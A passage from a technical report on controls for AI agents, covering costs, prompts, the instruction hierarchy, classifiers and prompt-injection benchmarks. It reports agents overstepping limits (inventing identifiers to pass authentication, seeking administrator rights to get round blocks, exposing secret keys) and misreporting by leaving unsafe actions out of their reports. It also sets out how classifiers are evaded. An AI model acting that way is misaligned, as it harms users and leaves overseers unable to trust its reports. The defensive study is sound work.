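Repeated attempts can also happen without an attacker. In the study of customer transactions that Dantas and colleagues describe, the blocked agents kept inventing customer identifiers to get past an authentication check. Dantas and colleagues suggest that refusals may be too rare in training data for agents to have learned how to handle them, but nobody has tested this explanation. Whatever the cause, blocking can increase the number of demands, so the estimate of $D$ should come from trials with the control switched on.

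### What a control costs

The price of a control includes much more than the work of building it:

- Building the control and connecting it to every tool that needs it.
- Writing the rules. The expert effort does not scale across domains, according to Dantas and colleagues.
- Computation and delay on each call. AgentSpec, a runtime monitor, takes milliseconds to evaluate a rule. The other five enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared gave no figure for their overhead, and none of the 38 studies measured the effect on the time to finish a whole task.
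- False blocks. A control that wrongly stops 0.5% of the coding agent's calls will stop about 1,000 legitimate calls a year. Even if it also catches all 20 deletion attempts, 98% of its blocks will be mistakes.
- Lost capability. An agent that can only read live data cannot make an urgent repair to it.
- Upkeep. A new model may attempt forbidden actions more often, or phrase them in ways that a classifier misses, so each change of model calls for new tests.
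- Human attention, which includes approving actions, investigating blocks and doing work that the agent can no longer do.

The total yearly cost, including the expected loss from failures that remain, is:

$$C = \frac{B}{Y} + U + N(c + f b) + A w + V + D p H$$

Here $B$ is the cost of building the control and writing its rules, spread over $Y$ years of use, and $U$ is yearly upkeep. $N$ is the number of legitimate calls, and $c$ is the cost of computation and delay per call. The false block rate is $f$, and each false block costs $b$. People spend $A$ hours a year on the control at an hourly cost of $w$, and $V$ is the yearly value of the capability the agent loses.

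The table applies the formula to two controls for the coding agent, again with invented figures. The classifier misses 1 deletion in 50, and each of its 1,000 false blocks costs $5. The read-only account fails on 1 demand in 10,000, because someone might configure it wrongly. It also forces staff to make 400 legitimate changes to live data themselves, at $15 each.

| Yearly cost | Classifier in the harness | Read-only database account |
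|---|---|---|
| Building and rules | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Upkeep | $4,000 | $500 |
| Computation and delay | $400 | $0 |
| False blocks | $5,000 | $0 |
| Human attention | $0 | $6,000 |
| Lost capability | $0 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss from failures | $4,000 | $20 |
| Total | $18,400 | $11,520 |

The cost comparison depends heavily on how often the agent has to change live data. At 4,000 changes a year instead of 400, the account would cost $65,520 and the classifier would be much cheaper. But the classifier's expected loss of $4,000 would still be twenty times what the company has decided to accept. The owner should therefore first rule out controls that miss the target, then use total cost to choose among the rest.

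Dantas and colleagues propose a similar procedure. They would first exclude any system that is too slow or whose language can express too few of the required properties. Among the rest, they would choose the one that lets agents complete the most tasks correctly and without a violation. No study in their review reported all three measures consistently enough for anyone to apply the procedure.

### Where expected loss misleads

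A $10 mistake that happens 100 times a year has an expected cost of $1,000 a year, the same as a $100 million loss with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000. But the company can easily absorb the small mistakes and might not survive the large loss. Harm that falls on customers may not appear in the company's accounts at all.

The estimate is also much less reliable for the rare loss. Testers can't easily distinguish a probability of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10,000, and the second figure would make the expected loss ten times larger. Past incidents are a poor guide to $H$, because the worst case may never have happened.

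For catastrophic harm, the owner should set a maximum probability directly, regardless of the savings from accepting more risk. An example risk matrix for IEC 61508 does this by classifying certain combinations of likelihood and severity as unacceptable under any circumstances. It may be impossible to verify that $p$ is as low as required, so it is often better to reduce the harm or the number of demands. The company could keep backups that the agent cannot reach, which would limit the damage from any deletion.

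IEC 61508's order of priority supports this. ISO/IEC describes it as inherently safe design first, then protective devices, then information for users. For the coding agent, removing the connection to live data is the safe design, a filter on commands is a protective device, and a warning in the documentation is information for users.

### How reliable the published figures are

The review by Dantas and colleagues gives engineers little reason to trust a published failure rate for a control they have not yet tested. They graded nine principal claims from the 38 studies they reviewed using GRADE, a scheme from medicine for rating the certainty of evidence. Seven claims received the lowest grade, Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Two received Moderate and none received High. The Moderate claims are that no agent scored above 60% on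 a broad safety benchmark, and that models usually produce grammatically valid formulas when they translate rules into temporal logic. Neither claim is about how well an enforcement mechanism works.

The seven claims include that runtime monitors achieve 100% compliance in closed domains and that blocking unsafe actions reduces the share of tasks done safely and correctly. The second claim lost three grades because it rests on one study, in one domain, with no confidence interval for its main figures. The grading was fairly generous because Dantas and colleagues started each claim at High, whereas GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at Low.

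The review also has weaknesses. A single reviewer selected the studies and extracted the data. When three authors screened a repeated search, they found 11 relevant records that the review had missed, and they all judged three of the included studies to be out of scope. The review also doesn't cover the private systems of large AI companies, which may have better data. These problems make the count of seven out of nine less certain, but they don't make the underlying studies stronger.

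Published rates are therefore best used as rough starting values until the owner has results from their own tests. Until then, the engineer can try a wide range of values for $p$ and check whether the choice of mechanism changes. For the coding agent it does not, because even a classifier that never missed a deletion would cost $14,400 a year, more than the read-only account.

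## Prompt instructions and model training

When the owner of a coding agent writes "never delete live data" in its prompt, the model that proposes each command also decides whether it breaks the rule. The same is true when a developer trains the model to avoid deletions. Both methods are soft enforcement, and neither has a separate component to stop a command the model misjudges. Almost every agent relies on them to some degree, partly because no other mechanism can make it polite or tactful, so engineers need to know how often and under what conditions they fail.

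### How an instruction acts on a model

A language model receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, are only one part of that sequence. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software selects one and repeats the process.

An instruction in a prompt changes the probabilities of a model's possible outputs. "Never delete live data" makes a delete command less likely, but not impossible. All the other text in the model's context also changes these probabilities, including error messages, impatient messages from a user and paragraphs from a web page.

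Developers often keep their rules in a file that the harness adds to the prompt. Wang and colleagues cite CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and .cursorrules in the code editor Cursor as examples. Baracaldo describes a prompt that, in one sentence, forbids a model from sharing personal data, requires it to verify claims and asks for a certain text format. A leak of personal data could harm the owner far more than a badly formatted answer, but nothing in the prompt indicates this.

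### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that prompt injection works because models often give text from strangers the same priority as text from the developer. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Their remedy was to train models to rank messages by source, with system messages first, then user messages, then the results of tools. OpenAI, where they worked, later added a separate level for the developer of an application:

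$$\text{system} \succ \text{developer} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{tool}$$

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define what a model should do with this order. Start from $\mathcal{B}_0$, which contains every response the model could give, and write $\mathcal{C}_i$ for the responses that satisfy the instructions at level $i$, counting from the top. At each level, the set of acceptable responses becomes:

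$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this leaves at least one response} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a system prompt limits an agent to questions about the company's products, and a user asks for an answer entirely in Spanish. A response can satisfy both instructions, so both apply. If the agent then reads a web page containing an instruction to answer only in English, no response can satisfy all three, and the agent should ignore the web page's instruction. The definition is exact, but training only makes responses that fit it more likely and does not guarantee them.

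Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible examples, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different priority levels. The model learned to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For the conflicting examples, it learned to give the answer it would have given without the lower-priority text, or to refuse if it could not proceed. Special tokens marked the type of each message so that the model could learn to tell them apart.

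Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the model ignored or refused some harmless requests.

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each task contained a high-priority rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a Python program that checked whether the response obeyed it. A second model wrote messages that conflicted with the rule, tried them on the current version of the model being trained, and revised them, so the attacks became harder as that model improved. Other tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure.

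After this training, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-priority rule in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. This is a large improvement, but a failure rate of nearly 12% is still too high for even the lowest safety integrity level. When system and developer messages conflicted, the rate stayed at 86%.

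If a Python program can grade a rule during training, a similar program could usually check the response before it leaves the system. The reason to train on such rules is to teach the model a habit that carries over to rules no program can grade. There is some evidence that the habit carries over. On a separate set of tests, often graded by a language model, the success rate in conflicts between system and user messages rose from 84% to 95% after such training.

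*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies two gaps in earlier published methods. None trains a model on more than three or four levels of the instruction hierarchy. They also do not include the severity of a violation in the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so a serious violation counts no more than a trivial one.

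### Training on refusals and written specifications

In refusal training, developers collect requests that the model should decline and reward it for declining them. They also need similar requests that it should accept. Otherwise the model may learn a shortcut, such as refusing every message that mentions a password, even when the password is not confidential.

In specification-based training, developers write a document that describes how the model should behave. People or other models then score responses against the document, and training makes the better responses more likely. This method can address questions that no Python program can grade, such as how frank to be with a worried customer. But a model may find ways to score well without doing what the document requires, which researchers call reward hacking. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks for this reason.

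A developer can also put a specification in the prompt. With a safety policy in the system prompt, GPT-5-Mini gave unsafe responses 6.6% of the time before the hierarchy training and 0.7% afterwards, without becoming less helpful. A prompt's effect thus depends on how the developer trained the model, so an owner who changes models may get different results from the same prompt.

### How often models follow the hierarchy

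McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, measured these differences across 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark*. They tested each configuration five times on each of 2,323 conflicts. In some conflicts, the user asks for something that would break a rule in the system prompt. In others, the user sets a harmless task and a tool returns text containing an unauthorised instruction. Some of the tool conflicts use simulated coding, retail and health-support agents, whose actions have lasting effects within the test. A program checks whether the model passed, with help from a language model when the rule concerns meaning.

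On average, the models followed the system's rule in 84.6% of conflicts with a user and resisted the tool's instruction 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The models passed more than 96% of similar tasks that had no conflict, so most failures did not come from inability to do the task. The table shows six of the configurations, and its last column shows how resistance to tool instructions changed when the system prompt included a detailed warning about them.

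| Model | Kept system rule against user | Resisted instruction from tool | Tool result without and with detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% → 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Grok 4.20 (R) | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% → 88.9% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 61.4% → 83.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% | 31.6% → 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% → 5.5% |

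Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite performed almost equally badly without the warning, but only Grok improved much with it. The warning takes minutes to write, so it is worth trying, but the owner has to test it on the model the agent will use.

Wording also mattered when users' requests conflicted with the rule. When McCauley and colleagues added instructions to reject attempts to override the rule, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. When they also prescribed the exact wording of the refusal, it fell to 85.0%. A pass now also required that wording, so the lower score does not prove that models broke the original rule more often.

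The models were worst at some rules that code can enforce easily. They obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a ban on a specific tool. A harness could enforce the ban on all calls by refusing to run any of them. By contrast, the models stayed within permitted topics and attitudes 93.8% of the time. Topic and attitude are often fuzzy properties, and there may be no hard mechanism to enforce them.

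The scores do not give the probability of a dangerous action, because most of the conflicting instructions were harmless (for example, to change the language of the answer) and models resisted unauthorised actions more reliably than changes of format. The scores could also overstate resistance to attacks, because the texts came from fixed templates and did not adapt to each model. Even among these fixed texts, changing how the tool result presented the instruction lowered average resistance from 75.4% to 64.0%.

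### Rules that disappear from the context

An instruction can affect the model's output only while it remains in the prompt. If a long task produces more text than fits in the model's context window, the maximum length of its input, the harness cuts or summarises older material. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that must not delete release files unless a certain verification succeeds. As logs and comments accumulate, the harness might cut this rule or summarise it as advice to clean up files when appropriate. If a user then asks the agent to finish the cleanup, it could delete the files without disobeying anything in its current prompt.

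The space available for rules and history is smaller than the advertised context window:

$$B_{\text{effective}} = W - T_{\text{fixed}} - T_{\text{output}}$$

Here $W$ is the window, $T_{\text{fixed}}$ covers the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the final request, and $T_{\text{output}}$ is the space reserved for the answer. Santos-Grueiro measures pressure as the length of the history divided by the space left for it after the rules are included. When this ratio is above 1, the history no longer fits.

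Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded tasks from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, and artificially raised the pressure from 0.5 to 3. A rule in the protected system prompt survived throughout. When the same rule was an ordinary message early in the history, what happened to it depended on how the framework shortened the text. One AutoGen method dropped the rule once pressure reached 0.75. Another kept it in 43% of cases at a pressure of 0.5 and in none at 3. In OpenHands, one method removed the rule at high pressure and another left a weakened summary of it.

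The highest pressure in the original recordings was 0.113, far below this point. The experiment therefore shows how a rule can disappear, but not how often this happens in practice. It is also unclear how much harm results. In a separate test with five models, Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe proposals in 90 runs, even though some runs had lost or damaged rules. By the 3/n rule, this result is still compatible with an unsafe proposal rate of up to about 3%.

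Owners can prevent this failure fairly easily by keeping standing rules in the system prompt and having the harness check, before each call to the model, that the full set fits. If it does not fit, the harness should fail closed by stopping the agent. In 48 tests where space was short, a harness that reinserted the current rules without this check let the agent continue with an incomplete set 25 times. With the check, this never happened. Ordinary code can therefore guarantee that a rule reaches the model, but not that the model obeys it.

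### Dangerous responses to ordinary errors

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when a harmless task runs into an error. The researchers asked agents to do tasks such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address, then simulated errors such as a missing file, a refused permission or a nonexistent web page. No attacker was involved. The agents ran in five harnesses, with models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

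The agent showed at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%). Some agents searched through unrelated files, weakened the security of a web connection or tried to email strangers for help. One agent that could not open a protected file discovered that it had administrator rights and exposed the file's secret value and an unrelated access key. Across all runs, the agents left about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final reports to the user.

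Jha and colleagues also ran the tasks without errors. In 406 successful runs, they found only one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity, so the errors, rather than the tasks, appear to have triggered the behaviour. Setting the model to reason for longer did not reduce it.

The 64.9% figure includes actions that an agent planned or attempted without success, and the medium category covers some fairly mild behaviour, such as advising the user to loosen a file's permissions. The rate also depends on the mix of errors, and more than half of the GPT-5 runs with an error used a missing web page. A language model did the grading. It agreed with human experts on 96.5% of behaviour labels, but a second model agreed with it only 82% of the time on whether a run contained unsafe behaviour.

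The users' requests did not forbid any of these actions, so the experiment shows how agents behave by default after training, not how often they break an explicit rule. An instruction to stop and report any error might help, but Jha and colleagues did not test one.

The findings also matter for hard enforcement, because a blocked action looks like an error to the agent. In the two scenarios with protected files, Jha and colleagues left a way around the protection by allowing administrator access without a password. With GPT-5 in one harness, Magentic-One, they counted 30 cases in 36 runs where the agent planned or tried to use elevated privileges. An engineer who adds a block should therefore expect the agent to look for ways around it.

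### Injection attacks on the latest models

Developers have made more progress against prompt injection, at least for some models. The best recent comparison comes from Trajectory Labs, which tested agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. In each one, an agent came across a malicious instruction while working on a legitimate task. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. Each agent faced every scenario 10 times, or 720 attempts per agent. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

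| Attack success rate | Without added safeguards | With the product's automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The column without added safeguards is more relevant here because the automatic reviews add a separate check on the agent's actions. The results in that column suggest that training can make a very large difference. An average of 0.09% across the three Claude models would correspond to two successes in 2,160 attempts, while 19.03% of 720 attempts is 137 successes.

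But the comparison has several limits. The attacks were optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. This could have made them more effective against other Claude models, or less effective if Anthropic had since corrected the weaknesses they exploited. Nobody adapted the attacks to the agents in the comparison, so a determined attacker might do better against any of them. All the agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser products. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

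The success rate of zero also has a margin of error. If all 720 attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 0.4% for each Claude model with automatic review. But the 10 attempts at each scenario are likely to have similar outcomes. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is about 4%. Even at 0.4%, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

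A model that resists injection may still act unsafely when there is no attacker. In a small pilot, Jha and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and found unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity in 53 of 80 runs. Trajectory Labs' comparison did not include Opus 4.8, so the results cannot be combined. Still, an owner who wants to prevent both injections and overeager actions should test for each separately.

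### GPT-6.1 Astra and regressions between releases

A newer model can be more capable but less likely to stay within its limits. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the company's standard for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done.

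Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression. These accounts give no failure rates, so they do not show how large the regression was.

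Jha and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's earlier models, where five of the study's 13 categories of unsafe behaviour became more common as capability increased. This is only suggestive, because they had relatively few runs for most models. But together with OpenAI's decision, it is a good reason to repeat safety tests before every change of model, even when the new version performs better at the agent's work.

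### Costs and suitable uses

Anyone who can describe a rule can add it to a prompt in a few minutes. The extra text slightly increases the cost of each model call, and testing is the main other expense. Testing can be affordable. Jha and colleagues spent about $1,250 generating their runs and $141 on the automated analysis, though they also needed experts' time to design the tests and check the grader.

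Training is mainly an option for model developers, because it requires access to the model's weights or to a fine-tuning service, as well as examples, graders and tests for side effects. It can also make a model worse in other ways. After Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on the hierarchy, its scores on science and mathematics tests held steady, but its win rate against an older model in ordinary conversations fell from 71% to 66%. Most owners can influence training only by choosing which model to buy. Models' scores on IH-Benchmark differ enough to make this choice an important safety decision.

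For a costly, concrete violation, neither mechanism is reliable enough by itself. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example would attempt 20 deletions a year without any instruction, at a cost of $10,000 each. If it ignored a prohibition as often as the average model in IH-Benchmark broke a system rule, the expected loss would be $30,800 a year. At the failure rate implied by the best overall score, the loss would be $4,400, still far above the $200 the company will accept. The benchmark does not measure deletions by this agent, but the agent's failure rate would have to be much lower than either benchmark rate to meet the target.

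The company should still include the prohibition in the prompt. If the instruction prevents most attempts, the read-only database account will have fewer to stop. The prompt can also explain that the agent has no permission to delete live data and should report a refused command instead of trying another route. The company would need to test whether this works.

Prompts and training are most useful where the right action depends on judgment. A customer-service agent may need to explain a refused refund kindly, recognise that a customer is distressed, or decide when to ask about a strange request. A developer can train such general habits into a model, and the owner can adapt them to the company's customers in the prompt. Occasional failures are acceptable if a person can correct them easily, but the owner should measure how often they occur in real conversations and revise the prompt when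 they become too frequent.

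## Classifiers that screen text and actions

A classifier is a second model that reads a text or a proposed action and estimates whether a rule forbids it. The harness then allows or stops the action based on that estimate, so the agent does not make the judgment itself. This is still soft enforcement, but ordinary code stops the action, and the agent's output cannot override that code.

An input classifier reads the user's message before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still generating it, and can cut it off partway. An action classifier reads a proposed tool call before the harness runs it. Chatbots mostly need input and output classifiers. The action classifier matters most for an agent, since a conversation that looks harmless can still lead to a tool call that deletes a database.

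### Where to set the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the harness blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden actions but also blocks more legitimate ones. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

Suppose the score is an accurate probability $q$ that an action is forbidden. A needless block costs $b$ and a missed violation costs $H$, so blocking is the cheaper choice when:

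$$qH > (1-q)\,b \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{b}{b+H}$$

If a false block costs $5 and a deletion costs $10,000, the coding agent's classifier should block any action with more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful. It will therefore block many actions that are almost certainly harmless. Real classifiers' scores are rarely accurate probabilities, so engineers usually set the threshold by measuring false blocks and missed harmful actions on sample data.

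Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a precaution. It calls these requests the "safety margin" and made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. In June 2026, asking "What is protein?" made the system switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. In August, a retrained classifier cut switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and training data, and it checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests. But it published no miss rates for either version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new one misses more dangerous requests.

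For the next model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide margin in cybersecurity but allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

An average false block rate can hide a much higher rate for a few users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with its safeguards active. A chemist would probably be wrongly blocked far more often than a novelist using the same product.

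The threshold also affects which of two classifiers is better. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared models that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. A small, specially trained model removed a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Claude Haiku with a few examples in its prompt. But Haiku left more of the risky permissions in place, so it was the better choice only for an owner who needed more than 84% of tasks to go through automatically.

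### A cheap first stage and a careful second

Running a capable model on every action takes a lot of compute. Many systems therefore use a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and a better one examines only what the first flags. The system blocks an action only if the second stage confirms the flag.

Let $m_1$ and $f_1$ be the first stage's miss rate and false block rate. Of the forbidden actions it flags, the second stage wrongly releases a share $r$. Of the legitimate actions it flags, the second stage wrongly blocks a share $g$. The whole cascade then has:

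$$m = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,r \qquad\qquad f = f_1\,g$$

The cascade misses everything its first stage misses, so engineers set the first stage to flag generously. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per action and the first stage sends a share $e$ of actions to the second, the average cost per action is $c_1 + e\,c_2$.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions. Each tool call first goes through two simpler checks. The first allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and specific commands the user has approved in advance. The second allows edits inside the project folder, because version control makes them easy to review. The classifier handles the rest, including other shell commands, web requests and changes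 to files outside the project folder.

Some users had approved every command in a programming language such as Python, which would have let almost anything skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends those broad approvals, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of approvals to suspend is bound to be incomplete.

The classifier's prompt has a fixed part, which explains how to work out what an action really does and whether the user authorised it. The owner can adjust three other parts, which list the trusted systems, the actions to block and the exceptions. By default, the only trusted system is the code repository in use, and there are more than twenty block rules. A request to "clean up my branches" does not count as permission to delete a batch of them.

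The harness gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent cannot sway it with a false justification, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action. The harness also withholds tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive through them. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives the file but can still block the tool call, since the user never asked the agent to send them.

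Anthropic tested giving the classifier other inputs. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested. With the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job whose name the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

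When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so everything in it would look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the work begins. It checks the second agent's actions again at the end and attaches a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

When the classifier blocks a call, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the program. These limits matter because agents often respond to an obstacle by trying riskier approaches, as Jha and colleagues found.

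### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic measured how often a classifier wrongly blocked tool calls by Anthropic employees and how often it allowed dangerous actions in two sets. One of these, the "overeager" set, came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
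|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Both stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt. The first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking, while the second reasons before it answers. By the formulas above, the second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage correctly flagged.

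The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval is about 9% to 30%. Most of that range is too high to meet even the lowest safety integrity level. The rate also depends on the sample, and was 11% for the planted commands in Anthropic's later study of 1,053 human testers.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Ajar* (2026), an independent measurement of agent defences, reports that auto mode allowed every call the researchers tried when they put the request in the user's own message. Engineers who build on such a classifier should therefore make sure that the harness never presents anyone else's text as the user's message.

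#### What the rates mean when danger is rare

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates the full pipeline produces:

$$9{,}990 \times 0.004 \approx 40 \text{ needless blocks} \qquad 10 \times 0.17 = 1.7 \text{ misses}$$

It also blocks about eight dangerous calls, so only one block in six is correct. The first stage alone would miss 0.7 dangerous calls on average but block about 850 legitimate ones. People who investigate blocks may start to assume that each is a mistake.

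Anthropic had the same problem after it discovered that chats with its contractors had run without biological weapons filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company used a model to search the chats and got 1,197 high-risk flags. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

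The number of blocks is poor evidence that a classifier works. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) cites denials in roughly 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto as a sign that the classifier "is doing real work". But at a false block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 calls has a 10% chance of at least one denial even if the agent does nothing wrong. Gusto would need to check whether the denials were correct.

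For the coding agent with 200,000 calls and 20 deletion attempts a year, these rates would mean 800 needless blocks and 3.4 deletions. The deletions would cost $34,000, but the company has decided to accept only $200. Even at the favourable end of the interval, about two deletions a year would get through. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Some users have drawn similar conclusions. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban the most dangerous commands in their settings, and a cloud engineer at Gusto checks each call himself when he works on production systems.

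### Later changes to auto mode

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real traffic. It did not publish a new figure for real overeager actions, so the 17% may be out of date.

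The company also added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should block even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to outsiders. The name is slightly misleading, because whether an action counts as a hard deny still depends on a learned model.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, which provides this protection, but programs that use the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, start with manual approval.

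Some dangers do not appear in the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that removes old build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records the effects. A language model compares these effects with the user's request, and Caper then keeps or undoes the changes.

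On tasks where a tool hid the harmful behaviour, 7.8% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems, including auto mode with a substitute model as its classifier. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. These results come from one run per task on the researchers' own benchmark. Caper also cannot undo anything that leaves the sandbox, such as an email. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the information a classifier receives can matter as much as its judgment. Anthropic's auto mode now gives its classifier a little more information by showing it the state of the repository before a command that might discard unsaved work.

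### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented filters for harmful text. They are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. It might allow explaining school chemistry but forbid helping someone buy restricted chemicals. A language model generated thousands of examples for each category, other programs translated and reworded them, and the researchers trained classifiers on the results. When the rules change, the developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

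One classifier screened the user's input and another screened the model's output. After each new token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate crossed a threshold. This let harmless answers appear without delay.

In tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier, stricter prototype had withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most dangerous questions. During that test, a software fault let through some text that the classifier had correctly flagged, so the mechanism that blocks flagged text needs testing as well as the classifier.

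In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that judges each answer together with the question. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they switched to cascades. The table shows each version of the system. In it, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

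| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
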